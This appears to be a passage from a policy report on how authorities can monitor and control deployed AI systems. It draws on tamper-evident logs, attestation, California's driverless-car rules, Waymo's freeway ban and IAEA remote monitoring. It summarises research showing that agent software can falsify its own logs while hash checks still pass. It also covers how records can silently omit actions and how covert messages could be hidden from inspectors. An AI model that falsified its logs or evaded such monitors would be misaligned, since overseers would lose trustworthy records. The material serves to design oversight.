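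The insurer's link also returns receipts, so it isn't strictly one-way. The insurer can limit the risk by accepting only a record number as a receipt and rejecting everything else. The insurer should also be the one to check and install updates to the link's software. If the authority could install them remotely, it would have a second way in, and so would anyone who broke into the authority.

However, a one-way link does not protect records after they arrive. The authority may be a more attractive target than any single insurer because it holds the records of 200 insurers.

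### Keeping less data at the authority

Those 200 insurers handle 5,000 claims a day each, or a million in total. If the authority kept every record for five years, a thief could copy the details of about 1.8 billion claims, compared with 90 million if it kept them for 90 days.

Deleting claims after 90 days helps less against an intruder who stays in the database. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were seeking long-term access to critical networks across several continents. An intruder who went unnoticed for a year would collect 455 days of claims, made up of the 90 days already stored and the 365 days added since. The authority therefore also has to monitor who reads the database and collect fewer fields. For example, it needs a customer's district, but not the street address, to notice that the agent is looking up the wrong weather.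 Collecting fewer fields also leaves the authority's own staff less data to misuse.

The Greek affair shows the harm of deleting too much. The authority can reduce this harm by keeping some records longer than others. It could turn claim records into weekly counts after 90 days, but keep the logs of who connected to the database for several years, since these contain little about customers. It should suspend deletion of both whenever it suspects a break-in or a faulty agent.

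The insurer can keep the most detailed files and answer the authority's questions about them. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warns that outside access to AI systems can expose trade secrets, safeguards against misuse and personal data, such as the details of loan applicants. It suggests giving access through an API, which lets the company control what outsiders reach. Someone who stole data from the authority would then get the answers to past questions but not the files.

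But questions travel into the insurer's network, so this arrangement lowers the risk of theft at the authority but raises the risk of intrusion at the insurer. The insurer can limit that risk by answering only approved types of question, such as the number of refusals in a district between two dates. Both sides can also keep a list of questions and compare the lists every week, which Vodafone could not do. If the insurer has answered a question that the authority never asked, someone else is probably using the connection.

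### Why telemetry is sensitive

Measurements can be worth stealing even if they contain no personal data. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) gives examples from data centres. Power use shows when a developer trains its models and how large they are, traffic data shows how customers behave, and a history of faults shows where the equipment is weak.

This matters most when the data goes to another organisation or country. A competitor could learn from the claims records how many claims the insurer handles per hour and how often it refuses them. If a developer's power readings go to a foreign authority, that country's government might learn about a new model months before its release. The authority's questions are also sensitive, because anyone who saw which insurers received extra questions could guess which ones it suspects.

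Cruzes recommends that each data stream carry rules specifying who may read which measurements, for how long, in what geographic detail and for what automated purpose. For example, a foreign authority might receive a region's total power use but not the figure for each site. Cruzes adds that engineers should set these rules when they design the link, because they are hard to add later. But the rules cannot stop someone who may lawfully read a figure from repeating it. The most sensitive measurements should therefore stay with the company unless the authority can name a decision that depends on them.

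### Showing that nobody altered the records

A checksum like the reactor link's detects accidental errors but not tampering, so the insurer should also digitally sign each record. The insurer's computer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the record, and the authority uses a matching public key to check it. If somebody changes a payment from 85 dollars to 35 on the way, the check fails, and nobody can produce a signature that fits the new amount without the secret key. The insurer must guard that key closely, because a thief could use it to sign false records.

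Signatures on individual records do not stop the insurer from later replacing one record with another and signing that too. A hash chain makes this harder by including the hash of the previous record in the calculation of each new one. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives a formula that, slightly simplified, is:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Its results are too long to work out by hand, so the following example uses a much weaker rule that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in dollars and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 11, and the agent makes payments of 120, 85 and 150 dollars.

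Record 1: 7 × 11 + 120 = 197, so the hash is 97

Record 2: 7 × 97 + 85 = 764, so the hash is 64

Record 3: 7 × 64 + 150 = 598, so the hash is 98

If someone changes the second payment to 35 dollars, its hash becomes 14 and the third hash becomes 48. If they delete the second record instead, the final hash becomes 29. Either way, anyone who remembers that the chain ended in 98 can tell that the records have changed.

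But a change can be detected only if someone outside the insurer has a copy of the latest hash. Otherwise, an insurer that controls the whole log could recalculate every hash after the change and present a consistent chain ending in 48. It could also delete the third record, leaving a valid chain ending in 64. The insurer's program could include the latest hash in each five-minute packet it sends to the authority. The insurer could then no longer rewrite the records covered by that hash without the authority noticing.

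Hash chains take little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured tens of microseconds per event for one hash-chained log, and the log's check caught every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials.

### Showing which software is running

Signatures and hash chains do not show which software produced the records, so the insurer could test one version of the agent for the authority and then deploy another. Hardware attestation can reveal the switch. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data separate even from the computer's own operating system.

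The processor calculates a hash of the software loaded there and signs a report with a key that traces to the processor's manufacturer. The authority compares the hash with the one for the approved version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of this evidence depends on the design of the environment, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses the same technique to let auditors check an AI model without exposing the model or sensitive data, and acknowledges that it also depends on hardware makers.

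Attestation is less available for large AI models than for ordinary software. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered it for models used through their APIs. Google and Amazon already sell protected environments for other computing, and Nvidia builds attestation into some AI chips, so Ansari thinks the companies could offer it within two to three years if a regulator required it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, finds that attestation on AI chips still needs research before governments can rely on it, partly because secrets can leak through a chip's power use and timing.

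Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing anything about a model's parameters, that the model produced a particular answer. Ansari finds that producing such proofs for frontier models takes far too much computing to be practical.

An authority can therefore ask for attestation of the insurer's own logging program now, but will often have to trust the model supplier about which model answered. Ansari also rates none of the 20 mechanisms in the study, including attestation, as adequate when a highly capable state runs the model.

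### Why a verified record can still be false

None of these methods proves that a record was true when the software wrote it. If the agent looks up the wrong town's weather and records "no storm found", the household loses its claim even though the signature is valid, the chain is intact and the approved software is running.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with the software that runs an AI agent and logs its actions. They made one such program falsify its own log in 28 runs, half by leaving out a reply from the model and half by adding a sentence the model never wrote. The log's hash chain passed the check in all 28. They also examined 16 widely available agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

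Some records are incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a program for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of 28 runs had gaps in their logs for this reason or one similar to it, and nothing in the logs showed that entries were missing.

Careful reading can miss such problems. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 logs in one place and showed the original and altered versions separately to human and AI readers. The AI model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

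Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record of the messages between the agent's software and the model. In their strictest test, comparing the two caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They controlled the computers on which the agents ran, which an authority normally would not. Still, the result is a good reason to pay for a second record before paying for more elaborate seals on the first.

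Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. If a company can leave an action out of its own records, those records look the same whether or not the action took place. So no reliable test can confirm from the records alone that every action followed the rules. Disproving that claim is easier, because one confirmed violation is enough.

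Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy, but determining its cause requires another record.

### Checking against independent sources

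For the claims agent, several outsiders hold records that the authority could compare with the insurer's.

| Source | What to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The decisions in their letters | People who complain may not be typical |
| The insurer's bank | Number and total value of payments | Contains nothing about refusals |
| The model's supplier | Number of calls to the model, and which version answered | The supplier may want to protect its customer |
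| The national weather service | Storms in each district | Does not show whether a household lost power |
| Inspectors | Files chosen at random in the insurer's offices | Slow and expensive |

The authority could use the supplier's records to confirm that the agent received the words "no storm found", but only the weather service could tell the authority that there had been a storm.

Customers are especially useful because they know about refusals. The insurer could print the random claim code on each decision letter, so that customers could check on the authority's website whether it had received the same decision. The authority could also contact people itself. If the insurer had withheld 5% of its refusals and the authority found 60 refused customers at random, the chance that all 60 appeared in the insurer's records would be:

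0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

So the authority would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing refusal. The customers have to be a random sample, because an insurer that wanted to hide refusals would choose people who seemed unlikely to complain. For example, the authority could survey households in a district after a storm and ask who had claimed.

When a software vendor sends the supervisor records from many clinics, the supervisor can check them against the clinics' own copies. This is useful because a clinic usually has less reason than the vendor to hide a flaw in the vendor's product, unless the clinic was also at fault.

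Inspectors can compare the insurer's files with the data the authority received over the link. They can also submit test claims through the ordinary website without telling the insurer which ones they are, then check that each appears in the authority's records with the right details. This checks the whole route from claim to record, including parts that the insurer's own hourly test might skip. Inspectors could also install their own recording equipment, as international nuclear inspectors do with tamper-resistant devices, but this seems excessive for small insurance claims.

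### Keeping records complete when systems fail

Records are hardest to keep complete when systems are under strain, which is often when an authority needs them most. A storm can bring the insurer ten times its usual number of claims on the same day that it damages networks and cuts power to computers. If a database crashes and loses its last few seconds of records, the remaining hash chain is still valid, so checking the chain alone would not reveal the loss.

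One safeguard is to make the agent wait until its record is on disk. Shaw tested a system that stores each decision before telling the agent whether it may act. Over 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, the system handled 155,946 requests, and every decision it returned was in the record. When Shaw instead let the database confirm records before they reached the disk, five runs lost a total of seven decisions. Every chain of records still passed its check, so the checks did not reveal the loss.

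This safeguard slows the system down. Storing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system wasn't busy, and one organisation's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second on a laptop. These limits would hardly affect the claims agent, which produces 60,000 records a day, an average of less than one per second, and about seven per second after a big storm.

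A stored permission does not prove that the agent acted on it. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions reached the requesting program after its two-second deadline, and another 287 requests never received an answer even though the system had recorded a decision. The authority should therefore count payments from the bank's records, not from the agent's permissions.

The authority and the company also have to agree on what the agent does when it cannot store a record at all. It can stop, or continue and leave a marker on a local disk for each unrecorded action. Stopping makes sense for an agent that transfers large sums of money, because an unrecorded mistake could be expensive and hard to trace. A hospital's triage model should usually continue, because patients keep arriving while engineers repair the log.

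Security measures can cause failures. If the insurer's signing key expired during a storm, the authority's computer might reject thousands of genuine records. It would be better for the computer to store them separately and mark them as unverified, and for someone to phone the insurer.

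## Acting on the data: warnings, orders and remote commands

An authority with data it can trust must decide how strongly and how quickly to respond. Driverless cars provide the best evidence, because authorities already receive data about them and have restricted their use several times. In April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits, adopted new rules on what companies must report and how the DMV can intervene. In November, it barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways.

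### What companies report in California

The table shows the main reports that California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires from companies whose cars are in public use.

| Event | What the company sends to the DMV | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The full crash report it files with the federal regulator | The federal deadline |
| Safety defect | A copy of its federal defect report | The day it files that report |
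| A driverless car gets stuck and needs human help | A summary of all such cases | Every quarter |
| Ordinary driving | Miles driven by each car | Every quarter |
| Police notice of a traffic violation | The notice or information about the incident | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |

The federal regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA then opened a preliminary evaluation.

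Cars must also store their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the data must be kept for three years. The DMV can ask for it, along with camera footage and the software's braking and steering commands.

Companies upload this data as spreadsheet files through a web portal, not over a data link. Even if a company had no collisions or stuck cars in a period, the rules require it to report that there were none.

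The DMV also dropped a statistic on test cars. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the car left self-driving mode, even if the test driver had only taken over as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a system failure. The change is sensible because the old figure counted precautionary takeovers against the software, but companies now have more room to decide what counts as a failure.

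### Police notices

Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, a police officer who sees one break a traffic law has, since 1 July 2026, been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the company. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the licence plate and confirmation that the car was driving itself. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to an employee who comes to the scene. Otherwise, the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the DMV.

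The section on notices sets no fine. A notice is mainly useful as evidence, because it lets the DMV demand video and sensor data and comes from someone outside the company. But an officer has to be there to see the violation.

### Telling a fleet to stay away

Emergency officials can also act without going through the DMV. Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, lets dispatchers, police officers and other first responders send a company an "emergency geofencing message", an instruction for its cars to leave or avoid an area because of a sudden danger, such as a fire. The message must specify the place, for example by address or coordinates, and how long the cars should stay away. Officials can extend that time if necessary.

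The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message. The deadline covers only passing on the order, and a car stuck behind a fire engine might take longer to leave. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the order.

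Officials also need a way to deal with a single car. The company must answer its emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and its remote staff must be able to stop the car or move it as an official directs. If the car has controls that let a person inside override the software, the company must give police and firefighters access to those controls and train them to use them.

### What vehicles upload in China

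Under its national standard GB/T 32960, China continuously collects data from battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles, whether or not they drive themselves. A unit in each vehicle sends readings to the manufacturer's platform, which passes them on to government-backed monitoring platforms. The readings include speed, position, mileage, battery voltage and charge, and the highest and lowest battery cell temperatures.

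The 2016 edition of the standard allows at most 30 seconds between reports. It also sorts faults into three levels, the third being faults for which the driver should stop at once or call for help. After a third-level fault, the vehicle must supply readings taken at most one second apart, covering the 30 seconds before and after the fault. The NRC once considered a similar buffer for reactor data.

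Under a trial guide that the transport ministry issued in December 2023, automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods commercially should send key operating data in real time to both the operator and the local transport authority. The data include whether the software or a person is in control, what the vehicle detects around it, any faults and any remote commands it has received. The guide doesn't define "real time" in seconds. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497, requires automated cars to carry a data recorder, but the recorder keeps its data in the car for investigators to read later.

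A stream like the one for electric cars would have been only partly useful in California. At 65 miles per hour, a car that reports its position every 30 seconds travels about 870 metres between reports, so it could pass through a short construction zone without sending a report from inside it. The authority would also need an accurate map of that day's closures, because the position and speed of a car in a closed lane look normal without one.

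### How Waymo lost access to California's freeways

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past signs for a closed ramp into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, Arizona, and on 19 April five more did the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* records that a Waymo safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars.

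Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and resumed them in late July, after updating the software. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were weaving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November. It bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in California, but not on other roads, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It continued to provide more than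 half a million trips a week on surface streets.

The DMV took about six days at most to act, and perhaps only one or two, depending on which source has the dates right. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame closure to 5 November and the Interstate 280 incident to the next day. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week. The public learned of the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

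### What the decision rested on

The DMV gave three grounds: the four cars in November, the similar incidents in May, and the failure of the earlier restrictions and repairs to prevent more. All three concern individual events. Potter notes that Waymo says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, so an authority that looked only at average crash rates might have seen no reason to act. But a low average crash rate does little to protect road workers if the cars don't obey the cones.

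The regular reports would not have alerted the DMV in time either. Waymo says nobody crashed in the Burlingame closure, so there was no collision to report. The next quarterly reports were not due until 31 December, and they cover stuck cars, system failures and mileage. A car that drives into a construction zone without detecting a problem may not appear in any of them.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the video of the highway patrol came from another driver. Video had also played a part in May, when a passenger filmed a Waymo car speeding through construction cones, according to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026). The DMV's rules list credible reports from the public or on "publicly accessible platforms" among the reasons for demanding information from a company.

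None of these news reports explains how the DMV learned about the three cars near Burlingame. The police could have sent a notice, the road crew could have complained, or Waymo could have reported the incident. The DMV could then have demanded the cars' video and software version. An authority should publish how it learned of an incident, because other authorities need to know which channels work. In this case, people at the roadside probably noticed the problem before it appeared in any routine report.

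Companies that monitor their deployed systems can find faults before the authority does. In September 2025, Waymo's field monitoring found that one of its cars had slowed for a school bus but driven on before the bus retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* shows that the faulty software had been in use since 20 August and that the first release without the fault came on 5 November. The fault therefore took 33 days to find and another 44 to repair. Even if an authority learns of such a fault on the day it is found, it still has to decide whether the cars may keep driving until the repair.

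### From signal to action

California's rules mostly leave decisions to "the department" without naming an official. A new authority should be more specific, so that nobody has to work out during an emergency who is in charge. The table lists who could decide at each step and compares California's time limits with possible ones for the insurer's claims agent that wrongly refused 50 households in the northern hills.

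| Step | Who decides | California's limit for driverless cars | Possible limit for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The analyst on duty | None, but urgent police notices must arrive within 24 hours | Two hours |
| Request for more data | The analyst | A "reasonable time", or less if a hazard may be imminent | One working day |
| Warning | The analyst's head of team | No separate step in the rules | Two days for the insurer to respond |
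| Restriction | A senior official on call | Immediate if there is an imminent hazard | Four hours to comply |
| Withdrawal | The head of the authority | 30 days' notice, or immediate if there is an imminent hazard | 30 days' notice |

Suppose the authority's software flags the 50 refusals on a Monday. The analyst first checks whether the alarm is real, since most alarms about rare faults are false. The national weather service confirms there was a storm, so she asks the insurer for 20 of the case files. They arrive on Tuesday and show that the agent looked up the wrong town. Her team leader warns the insurer and gives it until Thursday to correct the lookup and reopen the claims. If the insurer does nothing, the senior official orders it to have employees decide all storm claims. Withdrawing the agent would make sense only if the fault kept coming back or the insurer hid it.

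The analyst can request data on weak evidence, because a mistaken request wastes only a few hours of the insurer's time. A restriction needs stronger evidence and a more senior official. But an authority must be able to skip steps when people could die during the delay. The 15 working days that EU law allows for many corrections would be far too long when cars are driving among road workers.

A company must answer the DMV's requests, and the DMV can suspend its permit if it doesn't. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if the company gives it false information about safety. In October 2023, under earlier rules, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

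The DMV may restrict the number of cars and the hours, area, type of road or weather in which they drive, or require a person in the car. A company that disagrees with an immediate order has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force until then. That is right when the danger is serious, although a company that turns out to have been safe may lose three weeks or more of business.

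### Lifting a restriction

The DMV will let Waymo back on the freeways once it is satisfied that the cars can detect and handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has set no date. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which should produce some of the evidence the DMV needs.

The software update before the July return evidently did not solve the problem, so the authority should ask how much evidence is enough. Suppose Waymo drove past 300 closures without entering one. If the encounters were independent and typical, the DMV could be 95% confident that the cars enter fewer than 1% of closures. But a fleet that passes 1,000 closures a week could still enter almost ten of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake.

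Simulation can supply many of these if the simulated closures are as messy as real ones. The DMV could also let a small number of cars return first and require Waymo to report every closure they meet. This would take longer than accepting another software update, but if the problem recurred, the DMV would learn of it from the data before a driver filmed it.

### Should the authority be able to stop a system itself?

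In all of these cases, the authority or an emergency official tells the company what to do, and the company does it. The authority could instead have a remote stop command that goes directly to the cars. In the NRC's terms, this would take the authority beyond limited direction towards running the system. The commands that China's electric-vehicle standard defines for the vehicle's communication unit can, for example, restart the unit or display a warning, but they do not operate the brakes.

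Speed is the main argument for a stop command. A company has two minutes to pass on an area message, and in that time a car going 65 miles per hour travels more than two miles. A direct command could reach the car in about a second. The command would also work if the company refused to cooperate or its staff were overwhelmed. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent its remote staff so many requests for confirmation that some cars waited a long time for an answer and blocked the streets.

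The same event shows the danger of stopping many cars at once. Waymo provides about 500,000 trips a week. If an average trip takes 20 minutes, about 1,000 of its cars are carrying passengers at any moment:

500,000 ÷ 168 hours × ⅓ hour ≈ 1,000

An official who meant to stop one car but selected the whole fleet would strand every car, some of them on railway crossings or in front of fire stations. An intruder who stole the stop command could do the same deliberately and, unlike the misuse of wiretap functions in Greece, this could injure people within seconds.

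Even a command that works as intended can be unsafe. A car that brakes hard in a freeway lane may cause a crash behind it, and one that stops inside a construction zone may block the workers' way out. Choosing a safe place to stop requires knowing the car's surroundings, and the car itself can also choose badly. In the Cruise accident, another vehicle had knocked the pedestrian into the car's path. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

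Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If the DMV stops a car by remote command and a truck hits it from behind, the company can blame the command, and the DMV can blame the way the car carried it out. J. Carson Mark raised the same objection about the reactor pump. If the authority instead orders the company to act, the company chooses how to do so safely and is responsible for that choice, while the authority is still responsible for the order.

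A compromise would be a command that only starts the company's own safe-stop procedure. It could apply to one car or a small area, need two officials' approval and expire after ten minutes. Such a command reduces the harm from mistakes and makes sudden braking less likely, but the authority still has to protect the keys that authorise it.

For most AI systems, ordering the operator to act is better than sending the system a direct command. A direct command is worth considering only if seconds matter, stopping is safer than continuing, and the operator can't be relied on to respond. Stopping the claims agent is safer than letting it continue, since households can wait a day for their money, but a response within hours is fast enough. For driverless cars on a freeway, seconds matter, but stopping is often not safer. California's on-site override avoids much of this risk because it works on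 one car at a time and the person using it has to be on the scene, able to see what is around the car.

An authority that relies on orders needs to test that they work. It could send each company an area message for two quiet streets at three in the morning, without warning, and time how long the company takes to instruct its cars and how long the last car takes to leave. California's law allows such messages only for real emergencies, so drills would need a separate rule or the company's consent. If a company repeatedly missed the two-minute limit, the authority could restrict the size of its fleet until it passed a drill.

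## Supervision across borders

The California DMV could bar Waymo from freeways only within California, but the cars were on California's roads, where officials could stop them. An AI model may be developed in one country, run on servers in a second and used by people in a third. A national authority can then give orders to only some of the companies involved, and often not to the one that holds the records it needs.

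### One triage system in three countries

Suppose a chain of clinics in Kenya uses an AI triage system. An American company built the underlying model, which runs in a data centre in Ireland. After an update, the system starts ranking more sepsis patients too low.

The Kenyan health regulator can order the clinics to stop using the system and collect their patients' diagnoses. But it can't easily force the American company to explain the update or the Irish host to hand over its logs. American officials can question the developer, but they have few binding powers over frontier models and no harmed patients at home to justify using those powers. Irish officials could visit the data centre, but the EU's AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, so it probably wouldn't apply to a service for Kenyan clinics.

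A large market gives its regulators some leverage. The EU, for example, requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative there who answers to the authorities. If a small country demanded the same, a company might stop selling there.

Countries also depend on foreign governments for access to models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic revoked access to the frontier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a directive from the US Commerce Department. A regulator abroad would have had no say in the decision, even if hospitals in its country relied on one of those models. By May 2026, European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

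### How nuclear inspectors monitor from a distance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 under the United Nations, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The NRC's data link relies on readings from a plant's own computers, but the IAEA also leaves its own instruments at nuclear sites.

Cameras photograph places such as spent fuel pools. Seals on doors and containers show whether anyone has opened them, and some electronic seals pass light through a fibre-optic loop and record when the loop breaks. Unattended radiation detectors record when nuclear material moves past. Many of these instruments digitally sign their data and sit in housings that reveal tampering.

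Inspectors can check the instruments against each other. If a plant moves a container of spent fuel, the camera should show the crane, the detector should register more radiation, and the seal should record the opening. Inspectors can then compare all three records with the transfer the plant declared. If someone covers the camera lens, the detector still registers the fuel.

Since 1998, some instruments have sent their data straight to the IAEA, so inspectors do not have to collect it on site. At the end of 2022, the IAEA had access to more than 1,790 such data streams from 32 states. It had well over 1,000 cameras in the field and applied safeguards at about 1,300 facilities and other locations. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), expanding remote monitoring is still one of the agency's priorities, and it is also seeking cameras that work in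 harsher climates.

The IAEA aims to detect diversions of some nuclear materials faster than others. Its goal is three months for eight kilograms of plutonium in spent fuel, roughly enough for a bomb, and a year for ten tonnes of natural uranium, which needs much more processing. An AI authority could set similar goals for each kind of harm before deciding how often it needs data.

### Does remote monitoring save work?

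The IAEA estimated in 2010 that remote monitoring had saved about 277 person-days of inspection, which is small compared with the roughly 15,000 days its inspectors spent in the field in 2021.

The IAEA's annual figures from 1980 to 2022 do not confirm even this. After allowing for growth in nuclear material and in the number of agreements, each additional data stream was associated with about 2.5 more person-days of inspection a year. This does not mean that the streams created work, because inspectors may have used the time they saved for other tasks, and the IAEA may install more instruments where there is more to inspect.

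A change in the rules had a much clearer effect. Once the IAEA has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can inspect that state less often. For example, it may check a power plant's spent fuel once a year instead of every quarter. Each additional state under this arrangement was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year. An AI authority should therefore not expect a data link to reduce its workload unless it also decides which inspections the data can replace.

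Besides saving work, remote data kept the IAEA informed about places that inspectors could not easily reach during the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

### What Iran's removal of cameras cost

In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from equipment that inspectors had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, although the cameras kept running and Iran stored the recordings. In June 2022, it removed 27 cameras. The IAEA later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors use this term for an unbroken record that lets them rely on their earlier counts.

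Suppose the last reliable count was 1,000 centrifuge rotors and the workshops can make 100 a month. After a year without cameras, there could be between 1,000 and 2,200. If inspectors then find 1,500, up to 700 more could be hidden. New cameras would record future production but could not show how many rotors the workshops made during that year.

An AI provider that cut its data link for a year and kept no records would leave a similar gap. The authority could test the model afterwards, but it would not know which versions the provider had run during that year or whom they had harmed.

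When a state removes monitoring instruments, other governments can at least see it and respond. Inspections under Iran's older safeguards agreement also continued after it removed the cameras. The IAEA lost much more oversight in 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran suspended cooperation. The agency then could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

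### What the IAEA's authority rests on

The IAEA can install cameras only because states have agreed to let it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, and each signs an agreement with the IAEA that sets out the inspectors' rights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a division of labour in which states make commitments under the treaty and the IAEA verifies that they keep them.

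*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the IAEA can ask for a special inspection if routine inspections do not provide enough information. States can also grant wider access by signing an Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced after discovering undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea. By March 2024, 142 states had one in force. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, but its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

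*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the limits of this system. States with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. Discovering secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, because cameras at declared sites do not record activity at undeclared ones.

The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily. The same exception would matter even more in an AI treaty. The five include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, so it would leave out the companies that most need supervision.

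Member states also control the IAEA's money. Its regular budget has grown little beyond inflation since 1985, while its workload has kept rising. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* puts the unfunded part of its verification work at €69.1 million for those two years, up from €45.7 million in 2018–2019.

### Two designs for an international AI authority

An international AI authority could inspect companies or certify countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the two designs. In the first, modelled on the IAEA, international inspectors would monitor individual firms and data centres. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the second in 2023. It follows civil aviation, where an international organisation checks whether each country supervises its own airlines properly.

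For the Kenyan clinics, inspectors under the first design could visit the American developer and ask about the update. Under the second, they would ask whether the United States has an authority that can obtain the answer and pass it to Kenya. Certifying countries takes fewer international staff and intrudes less, but it only works if national authorities are competent and willing to act against their own companies. An organisation could also combine the two designs by starting with certification and inspecting a few sites to check the national authorities' work.

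### Inspecting a data centre without seeing the model

Inspecting a data centre creates a risk of theft that monitoring a nuclear fuel pool by camera does not. The parameters of a frontier model are very valuable, and anyone who copies them has the model, so an operator will not let a foreign inspector read its traffic.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

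1. The gateway calculates a hash of the data that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
2. The operator stores the data.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and repeats the computations.
5. The inspector learns whether everything matched but does not see the data or the model.

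Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can check whether the gateway is secretly sending out its model. To guard against messages the operator might hide in the traffic, the gateway evens out the timing and rewrites unused or freely chosen parts of each packet's header, using random numbers that both sides generate together.

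Random sampling keeps the inspector's work small. If the operator misreports one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are in total. The operator's storage is a bigger burden. Chatbots often send their answers one word fragment at a time, each with about 200 bytes of packaging. A data centre that produced a million fragments per second would have to store about 17 terabytes a day:

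1,000,000 × 200 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 17 terabytes

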